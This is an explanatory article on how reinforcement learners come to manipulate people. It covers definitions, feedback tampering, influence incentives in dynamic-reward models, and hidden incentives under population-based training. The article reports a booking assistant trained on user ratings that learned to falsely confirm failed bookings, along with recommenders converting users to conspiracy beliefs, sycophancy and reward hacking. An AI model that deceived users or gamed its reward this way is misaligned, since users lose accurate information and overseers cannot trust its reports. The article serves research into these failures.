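# Reinforcement learners that manipulate people and institutions: the theory and the evidence

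## What counts as manipulation by a reinforcement learner?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a software system tries actions and a training algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. The reward often comes from people or depends on an institution such as a market. The system can then earn more in two ways. It can do its task better, or it can mislead people, flatter them, or change what they want. Researchers worry about the second because it can happen without anyone planning it, and a reward that people can give for the wrong reasons may be enough to cause it.

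A user asks a ticket-booking assistant, which is a language model, for three seats at the musical *Hamilton* as an anniversary surprise for their parents. The assistant calls a search tool and gets a database error, but the user sees neither the call nor the error. Users tend to rate the conversation badly if they hear about an error and well if they hear that the booking went through. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such ratings from simulated users, and it learned to confirm bookings that had failed.

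### Reward, policy and human feedback

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, and is usually a neural network. For a chatbot, the action is a reply, chosen in light of the conversation so far. Training repeats three steps. The policy produces replies, some process gives each a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the network so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where T is the number of steps that training counts. This expression doesn't include how the reward was obtained, so if a false confirmation and a true one both earn nine out of ten, training reinforces both.

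Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers base the reward on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of a model's output, typically by picking the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. A reply can therefore earn a high reward without being useful, either because the reward model predicts the judgements badly or because the judgements themselves are wrong. Reward hacking is the general term for scoring highly on the measured reward while failing at what the designers meant it to measure.

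Who judges the outputs matters a good deal. Annotators are paid by a developer to rate outputs. Users are the people the product serves, and their feedback can be a thumbs-up, a reaction or simply continued use. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback appeals to companies because it costs nothing to collect, tracks the satisfaction and engagement that the business depends on, and lets a model adapt to each customer. It is also easier to exploit. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, so training can only find tricks that work on annotators in general. The model does have information about a user, who has just described their situation and may also have a stored profile, so training can fit the trick to the person. Some blind spots affect both groups, and an annotator who could not see the failed tool call would probably have liked the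 false confirmation too.

### Incentive, covertness and harm

It is easy to call the false confirmation a lie, but it has proved much harder to say in general which learned behaviours are manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for a definition that would cover manipulation no designer intended, and found no consensus to build on. They describe the range of possible definitions using four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

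In the informal sense, a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. (In a stricter sense, an objective has an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal for it changes people's beliefs or preferences from what they would otherwise have been.) Incentives explain where manipulation comes from and help designers see where to intervene, since a behaviour that isn't rewarded is less likely to develop. But they don't define manipulation, because a system may never find the manipulative behaviour that would be rewarded, and a network with random weights could, with extremely low probability, manipulate people skilfully without any reward having favoured it.

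Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not, which leaves manipulation for cases where the person does not know.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, using examples that are hard to dismiss. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers know why. A subscription service makes cancelling so tiresome that customers give up (designers call this a "roach motel"), though they can see what it is doing. Calling these cases coercion seems strained, because coercion in the usual sense leaves a person only one acceptable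 option, and the customer can still cancel. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if exposure ends manipulation by definition, the burden of stopping it shifts to the victims, who must learn to spot it.

Another question is what has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires a hidden goal, with an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user doesn't know about. Few users know what objective a chatbot was trained to pursue, so on a loose reading nearly everything a chatbot does would fit this definition. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower definition, which also requires the hidden influence to exploit vulnerabilities in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions. The booking assistant meets both definitions because it conceals a particular fact that the user needs.

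Harm may be the hardest of the four criteria to apply, though it seems the easiest to include. Changing the default on an organ-donor form changes how many people register, largely through inertia, and some would call that manipulation even though it serves a good end. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts a person's capacity to deliberate, but does outcome harm only if it changes the person's beliefs or behaviour against their interests. EU law leans towards outcomes, since Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. In experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's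 messages did not consistently predict whether participants changed their minds or actions, so a regulator who counted cues could identify different systems from one who counted changed minds.

Outcome harm also needs a baseline. On one account, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would on balance have been better off without it. The person's earlier self is not a suitable baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better; a news recommender that leaves a reader well informed has changed that reader's beliefs. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how the person would have changed with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean a chronological feed, a rival company's product, or no platform, and each choice builds in a view about which changes are acceptable. Others would avoid that judgement by treating all intentional influence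 as manipulation. An RL system that chooses the order of maths exercises for schoolchildren would then count as manipulative, because its purpose is to change what they believe about maths.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Intent is the most disputed feature. Most definitions written for humans require it. Daniel Susser and co-authors define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. The philosopher Robert Noggle has described it as an attempt to trick a person into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. If they don't, the booking assistant manipulated nobody under these definitions.

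One solution is to use a less demanding definition of intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about minds or moral status. Henry Ashton, a co-author, had earlier proposed a test modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

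Some notion of this kind is useful because it separates accidents from patterns. During training, a policy samples replies partly at random, and one of them may happen to be a false confirmation. That reply is an accident even though the reward favours it, whereas an assistant that gives a false confirmation whenever the tool fails shows a pattern.

Foresight is hard to measure. Checking for it directly would require reading the system's predictions about the world, which in a language model lie somewhere in the weights. The model's written reasoning is weak evidence. Williams and colleagues had their trained models reason on a hidden scratchpad and found text there that endorsed deceiving users, supposedly for the users' own good. They drew no firm conclusion about intent, because earlier work had shown that such text may not reflect the process that produces the answer. Zachary Kenton and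 co-authors propose a more behavioural test, which checks whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For the booking assistant, that might mean showing users the tool's errors, letting training continue, and seeing whether the false confirmations disappear.

Another approach is to define manipulation by a system's output, regardless of the system's intent or internal processes. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count an output as manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from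 the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions.

Klenk doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. He proposes asking why the influencer used this means of influence and not another. On his account, influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain the means used. The manipulator uses whatever works, whether or not it reveals reasons. He adds that these aims can be understood as functions, without any intentions. A "watch next" button would then be manipulative if it exists to keep people watching and its function does not include showing them reasons to watch.

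This criterion may fit reinforcement learning too well, since the training loop keeps whatever scored highly. Even a truthful reply would seem to come from the same indifference if training reinforced it only because raters liked it. A defender of the criterion could answer that when raters check the facts and score for accuracy, training selects partly for giving good reasons. The verdict then depends on what the ratings measure, which a developer can at least investigate.

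Lawmakers also have to choose whether to require intent or let an effect suffice. A 2023 draft of the EU ban, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, covered techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting people's behaviour, so an effect could be enough. In contrast, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed defining a related term, deception by an AI system, as an intentional act.

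For a trained system, it seems best to leave intention out of the definition and treat it as a separate question about particular systems. Manipulation is then influence that the target would not endorse and that works covertly or by exploiting a weakness. The cookies, the roach motel and the false confirmation all count as manipulation under this definition.

### Persuasion, deception and sycophancy

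Honest persuasion also changes minds, and can do so on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as influence through honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Such persuasion can still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts good arguments for feeding a child a nutritious meal, unaware that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because a single conversation often contains both. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and also shame the client about their body.

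Deception means causing false beliefs, and most of these authors treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also work without false beliefs, as when someone plays on another person's guilt. Deception doesn't require false statements. For example, a person who wants to keep a friend off a plane can list real, recent crashes to make flying seem more dangerous than it is.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Unlike the other cases, it need not change anyone's mind. For example, a chatbot may repeat a user's existing political opinion and get a high rating for it. Sycophancy starts to become manipulation when the agreement exploits a weakness, as when a chatbot tells a gambler who is trying to stop that one more evening will do no harm. Williams and colleagues use "feedback gaming" for the wider category of earning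 good feedback in harmful ways, meaning ways that do not serve the person who gives it. They preferred it to the older term "feedback tampering" because they thought that term suggested deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values.

### Where manipulative output comes from

The same manipulative sentence can have four different origins, and much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

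Imitation is the simplest way for manipulation to arise. Language models learn from novels and internet text, which contain plenty of manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues note that it is difficult to filter out because it can be subtle. A model may then reproduce manipulative behavior when a prompt calls for it, even without any reward for influencing people.

An operator, meaning whoever deploys the model, can also ask it to manipulate people. In the Google DeepMind experiments, researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and, in one condition, also told it which manipulative cues to use. Shen and colleagues wrote hidden incentives, some harmful and some benign, into GPT-4o's instructions and measured how much beliefs shifted among people who asked it for everyday advice. Their dataset covers 1,035 participants. Such studies measure what a model can do to people when told to, but they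 cannot show that training would lead a model to do it unasked.

Third, developers can make influence the stated goal of training, for instance by rewarding a customer-service model for each sale. Klenk discussed this in 2024 as a possible future use. A system that learns to sell well under such training shows that it can influence people. But because its designers trained it to do so, its success is little evidence of whether a system with some other goal would come to influence people on its own.

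Reinforcement learning is a distinct worry because the learner can discover manipulation during training. It is rewarded for something else, such as approval, viewing time or a solved task, and learns that influencing people is a means to it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender, trained with rewards for engagement, that steers viewers into a long video series, where they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours. They suggest, more tentatively, that RLHF may have taught chatbots an authoritative tone because it persuades raters even when the content is wrong.

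To tell whether a model discovered manipulation or imitated it, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training. The booking experiment allows this comparison because its starting model had been through safety training and showed almost no problematic behavior. But its users were simulated, so although it shows what a learner can find in a simulation, it can't establish how often real users would reward the same behavior. The most realistic test would examine a deployed system with its actual users. Outsiders would need access that only the company can grant, and the company has little to gain from a finding of manipulation.

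## Why can changing people's minds raise reward?

The booking assistant's false confirmation earned a good rating because the user believed it. A reward that depends on someone's judgement also depends on whatever shapes that judgement, including the system's own replies. Two lines of theory make this precise. One traces the causal route by which influencing a person can raise reward, and the other adds up the rewards for a person whose preferences change along the way.

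### From action to belief to reward

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that raise their reward by interfering with the process that produces it. They distinguish this from reward gaming, in which a system exploits a mistake in the reward but leaves the process alone. When people's feedback trains the reward model, a system can interfere by influencing that feedback, which they call feedback tampering.

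An agent can tamper with its feedback with or without influencing anyone's mind. Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical robot that learns from a button on its head, which the user is supposed to press. The robot finds that banging its head against a wall works too. In another hypothetical case, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds influences its user by asking a question phrased so that almost anyone would answer "rocks". They also describe a case they label "possibly real", in which a social network that optimises for likes gradually wears down a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes what it serves.

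They also give a small numerical example. A system moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user values each kind of object at either +1 or −1, and the system isn't told which. It can visit an expert, who reports the user's tastes correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything, and the reward model treats either one's report as correct. Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach, and each is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. After seeing the expert, the system pushes in only what the user likes, for an expected reward of 1. After seeing the fool, it pushes in both objects and gets a certain reward of 2, although on average they are worth nothing to the user. A system that maximises reward therefore visits the fool.

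To find such opportunities in general, Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for events and facts in the world, and diamonds for the rewards that the system maximises. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. For a chatbot that learns from ratings, one path of arrows runs from the reply to the user's belief, from the belief to the rating, and from the rating to the reward. (Their own diagrams fold the user's belief into the general state of the world, but the analysis is the same if the belief has a circle of its own.)

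A system can gain by changing a person's belief only if its decisions can affect that belief and the belief can affect its reward. If the belief affects the reward only through the system's own later decisions, then changing it is useful to the system only for getting better information.

If a system's reward depends on what the user really prefers, and the system treats feedback only as evidence about those preferences, misleading the user would spoil its evidence. It has an incentive to make the feedback more informative, which could still be unpleasant for the user (Everitt and Hutter mention forceful interrogation), but it gains nothing by pushing the feedback upwards. When the ratings set the reward directly, with no later decision in between, the system may have an instrumental reason to control the user's beliefs, which means it would change them as a means to reward.

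Such a path gives the agent only a possible reason to influence people, because the diagram's arrows don't show how strong an effect is or whether it is positive or negative. The agent gains nothing from tampering if the reward model ignores feedback, or if the reward is at its maximum whatever happens. Misleading the user may also bring less net reward than doing the task. The absence of such a path from a correct diagram rules the incentive out, but when there is one, someone still has to work out whether influence would raise reward.

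### A person whose preferences change

To explain why changing people's minds can raise reward, we need a model in which people can change. The standard model in RL is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and a single reward function that always gives the same step the same score. This works for chess, where the value of checkmate doesn't change. But a person may ask an assistant today to refuse all their future requests for fast food, then ask it for a burger next month. A single fixed reward function cannot represent both requests as what the person wants.

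Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the single function with a family of them. Their dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything about the person that affects how they evaluate a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
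- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and the person.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to that step when in cognitive state θ.

The scores are meant to be those a good reward-learning method would produce from this person at this moment, so they include the person's biases and passing moods as well as their considered preferences.

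As their baseline for influence, Carroll and colleagues use a policy that always does nothing, written π_noop. People change under that policy too. The probabilities of the different sequences of cognitive states that a person might then go through make up what the paper calls the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

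Here H is the horizon, the number of steps over which training counts rewards. An influence incentive, in the strict sense introduced earlier, exists only if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one optimal policy left the person as they would otherwise have been, a developer could in principle get the full reward without influence. The definition covers good influence, such as teaching, as well as bad. Applying it to a news feed also requires saying what "doing nothing" would mean, which is difficult.

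This notion is broader than the one in the causal diagrams. Suppose a developer rewards a system purely for acting at random, and random actions happen to change what people want. No path runs from people's wants to the reward, so the system gains nothing from the change. Every optimal policy still changes what people want, and Carroll and colleagues count that as an influence incentive. Some earlier work treated such side effects as fairly innocuous, but Carroll and colleagues think it is unsafe to assume this.

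### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is a recommender that at each step can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. With his original outlook, Bob scores a step with conspiracy content at −100 and a step without it at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at +100 and −100 respectively.

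Suppose each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step. The total is then R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + … + R_θ_{H−1}, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. They argue that recommenders trained with RL on clicks come close to maximising it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

| Steps counted | Do nothing every time | Show conspiracy content every time |
|---|---|---|
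| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and converting Bob earns 100H − 200, so conversion earns more once there are at least three steps, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. The agent loses reward on the first step but recovers it because converted Bob is much easier to please, giving 100 a step where original Bob never gives more than 10. If converted Bob gave only 10 a step, the agent would never recover the initial loss. Some other kinds of influence raise total reward only over a short horizon.

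In the example, Bob reports exactly what he thinks of each step, both before and after his views change, and the recommender still earns the most reward by converting him. Collecting more honest ratings would therefore not remove the incentive to convert him.

The recommender could be defended on the grounds that it made Bob better off, because if converted Bob really values each step at 100, he gains more than original Bob lost. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument adds up a person's satisfaction over time and treats a point from one self as worth the same as a point from another. Philosophers and economists have long disputed both assumptions.

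The defender could also say that if conversion were terrible, original Bob would have scored it far enough below −100 to outweigh all the later gains. But original Bob would then be choosing his score strategically, with the horizon in mind, and converted Bob could raise his own scores in response. Each could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's forever. This reply to the defender seems fair, although it doesn't show that real-time reward is the wrong standard, because a reader who accepts the sum as a measure of welfare can also accept the result. The two sides disagree about whether the influence is bad, and the incentive exists either way.

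### Letting the original person judge

An obvious remedy is to use R_θ₀, the preferences the person had at the start, to score every step. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward. A developer would get something like it by learning a reward model from a person once and then training a system against that fixed model. If later preferences don't count, the system seems to have no reason to change them.

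This works for original Bob. The best policy is to do nothing, which earns 10 a step. But if the developer learns the reward model after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he drifted back to his original outlook, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Learning a new reward model every few months might not help, since a Bob whom the system has kept in that state will ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot could do something similar to a client who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, by encouraging those patterns past the point where he would have begun to question them.

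Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. A man, also called Derek, has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. His initial preferences rank that outcome highest, so the optimal policy pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Living as a poet then makes him dislike being one, and he scores each step of that life at −10. Replacing this arbitrary number with −1,000 wouldn't change the optimal policy, because only his initial preferences count.

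Under initial reward, the system is rewarded for bringing about the life Derek wanted, and that life changes his opinions. The system gains nothing from the new opinions themselves, so the original intuition was partly right.

A system maximising real-time reward would leave Derek alone, which is the better outcome for him, but it would convert Bob. Scoring by the person's final preferences is no safer. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this, because annotators compare replies after reading them and being affected by them. Final preferences favour converting Bob even when training counts only a single step, because he does the scoring after he has changed. The paper compares eight objectives, and each one either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing.

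### Which self should judge?

Bob's case is hard because his two selves disagree about what the system should do. Original Bob wants it never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants it always to show it, even if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every cognitive state the person could reach. If such a policy exists, the developer can adopt it without choosing between selves.

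Most people would side with original Bob because of the story, not the numbers. The paper shows this by changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Every number and transition matches Bob's case, yet the nudge looks much more acceptable. One could argue that energised Diana is the better judge of her own life, though one could also argue that tired Diana is entitled to stay on the couch. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so if it protects Bob, it never nudges Diana.

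Critics can object that the description is incomplete because it omits whatever makes conspiracy theories different from exercise. Carroll and colleagues grant that their result depends partly on this omission, but reply that eliciting everything relevant from people would be very difficult, especially as a set of rewards. A social media platform would need this information for hobbies, travel, political parties and anything else its content might affect.

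A more technical suggestion is to include the person's cognitive state in the state of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. This turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but someone must still decide which self's score to use as the reward at each step. The most natural choice is the self who is present at that step, which leads back to real-time reward.

Others would look for a person's true preferences, the ones they would have if they were fully informed and unbiased. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single true set exists. Even if it does, a developer could find it only by correctly modelling every bias in the person's feedback, or by getting the person into an ideal state of mind and asking them then, and neither looks feasible. The developer then has to decide which version of the person to trust, and may do so without noticing, just by choosing when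 to collect the ratings.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

All of these results describe optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Everitt and Hutter treat incentives as an indication of how systems will behave as they become more capable, but note that actual behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed.

Bob's example shows how large the gap can be. Over three steps, the recommender has eight possible sequences of actions. Doing nothing throughout earns 30, and the only sequence that beats it is showing conspiracy content at all three steps, which earns 100. The other six earn between 10 and −300. If a learner that starts out doing nothing tries the content at just one step, its total falls to −80 or −190, depending on the step. Unless it happens to try the content at all three steps, it may settle on leaving Bob alone, even though the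 incentive to influence him remains. A recommender with many users might discover the better sequence more easily, because some users will already be conspiracy theorists, and their clicks would show how well the content does with believers before the system had converted anyone.

Carroll and colleagues also assume that the person's reward functions, and how they change, are already known, though these are the facts that matter most in practice. They offer their examples as proofs that each objective can fail, and call for work with real human data. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist after one recommendation because they stipulate it. If a real Bob needed fifty recommendations, each with a reward of −100, converting him would still raise total reward eventually, but only for a system trained to count reward over more than a hundred steps, and only if Bob was still using the app by then.

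## When does a learner find and use that incentive?

A recommender that would score higher by converting Bob may finish training without ever having tried to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish what an objective rewards from what a learner does. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, that learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

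Ordinary machine learning already relies on hiding incentives. A model would get a better test score by fitting its predictions to the test answers, so an incentive to do so exists. Researchers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

Krueger and colleagues studied auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a learner's inputs that the learner itself causes. This shift can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so has fewer crashes to predict. But a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks could raise its score either by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. A myopic learner counts only the present step and ignores how today's articles affect tomorrow's readership, so one would expect it not to find the incentive to drive readers away.

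### Two small tests

To check this, the researchers built two "unit tests", environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed is expected to pursue it. A learner passes each test if it ignores a way to make its own future easier.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the variance of y₁ drops to zero on the next step, which makes y₁ perfectly predictable. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets, but its equations and results use this version.) This prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on y₂ now and removes the whole variance of y₁ from the error on the next step. If that variance is large enough, a learner that took future errors into account would predict more than 0.5 for y₂.

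The RL test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the training algorithm ignored future reward. The agent is meant to defect under this setting, and cooperation is a sign that it has found the long-term incentive.

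Learners trained with plain algorithms passed both tests, almost never acting on the hidden incentive. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training (PBT), which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many learners side by side. After every T steps it ranks them, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. It copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, so it also selects for behaviour. With PBT and a large population, the learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the reward were unchanged. Failure was more likely with larger populations, which more often contain an unusual learner that does well by investing in the future, and with shorter intervals, which give PBT more rounds of selection.

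One explanation is that PBT ranks learners after several steps, when earlier sacrifices have increased their rewards. However, PBT also produced cooperation when T was 1. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploited a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, and PBT copies it over a cooperator. Two steps after the switch, both defectors earn −1/2, so PBT begins to replace them with cooperators.

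They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps produced cooperation only when T was more than 1, which fits the first explanation. For the second, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on the future, so it simply kept a running average of the reward each action had earned. The agent mostly repeats its last move, so each action's average comes largely from steps that followed the same action. The average for cooperating can then be as high as the average for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when it was started artificially with a planted memory of a bad defection and an initial state of cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect, so the result shows only that a nominally myopic algorithm can fail to act myopically.

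### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to another copy after each step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the next learner to arrive, improving a rival's ranking instead of the agent's own. In the unit tests, this reduced undesirable behaviour to nearly its level under plain training. The main exception was PBT with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

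Context swapping didn't work in the researchers' third environment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses which article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top always increases that user type's interest in it. How often a type returns depends on how much it likes what it sees. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks, and PBT selected among 20 such networks by their accuracy.

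The users changed even without PBT, because the researchers had built those effects into the simulation. PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the user base and the users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Since a more accurate recommender might cause more change anyway, it is fairer to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. In that comparison, PBT caused more change than plain training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong learners can exploit the incentive.

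Adding context swapping to PBT had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed. The researchers think it doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site drift apart, so what works in one may not work in another. The simulation is crude by their own account, and its results depended on the user base changing faster than individual interests. It still seems a useful warning against relying on incentives to stay hidden, since an engineer could add PBT just to speed up training.

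A company can create an outer loop without any special algorithm. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that pick whichever video they predict will lead to the longest viewing session. Each choice looks myopic, since the system doesn't plan its later recommendations. But the company retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions, deploys it and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that this amounts to policy improvement, a standard RL procedure, and that with accurate enough predictions it converges on the policy RL would find for the whole session. They caution that inaccurate predictions and a changing environment may weaken the effect in practice.

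### How the horizon matters

Researchers had disagreed about whether a short horizon makes influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two sides by showing that the horizon affects influence in three ways.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If making a person dependent on an app takes twenty steps, a learner whose training episodes last ten steps can't carry out the whole strategy, so training can't reinforce it.

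A longer horizon can also make influence worth its cost, as when converting Bob began to pay at three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 1, for a simple class of their dynamic reward MDPs (the decision processes in which a person's scoring can change). The person has two possible cognitive states, the original θ₀ and an influenced one, θ_Δ. Every action has a certain outcome. The person reaches θ_Δ only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state of the world that it can reach, and once there can never return. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the long-run average reward of policy π, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ, with each step scored by the person as they are at that step:

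r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × (total reward over the first h steps)

Let s₀ be the starting state of the world, s′_Δ the state just after the influence action, and Π₀ the set of policies that never influence the person. The theorem's condition is that, for some policy π and some ε > 0,

r̄(π, s′_Δ, θ_Δ) − max_{π′∈Π₀} r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

If this holds in a finite problem, meaning that the influenced person can yield a higher average reward than the original person ever could, then all optimal policies influence the person once the horizon is long enough. The proof relies on the learner having to give up reward only once to influence the person. Averaged over more steps, that loss shrinks towards zero, while the lead in total reward from influence eventually exceeds ε times the number of steps.

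The theorem does not specify how long is long enough. If influence loses the learner 100 points at first and then gains it a tenth of a point per step, the learner needs more than 1,000 steps to make a net gain. The theorem also does not cover people who can change back, though Bob's case shows that influencing them can produce a net gain too.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can make the learner account for harm that its influence does later. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. A user who still trusts the site gives clickbait a higher immediate reward, but then becomes disillusioned and gives lower rewards. Clickbait is therefore the best choice for a trusting user if the recommender looks only one step ahead, but news is best if it looks two or more steps ahead each time it chooses. So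 even the shortest possible horizon leaves an incentive to influence people, and in this case it creates one that a longer horizon would remove. If training counts rewards over a fixed number of steps, the optimal policy shows a trusting user clickbait on the last step, because the lower rewards come after it.

Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They point out that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a system to learn how to make people addicted.

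As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the third and one point less on each step after that.

| Steps counted | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
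| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive.

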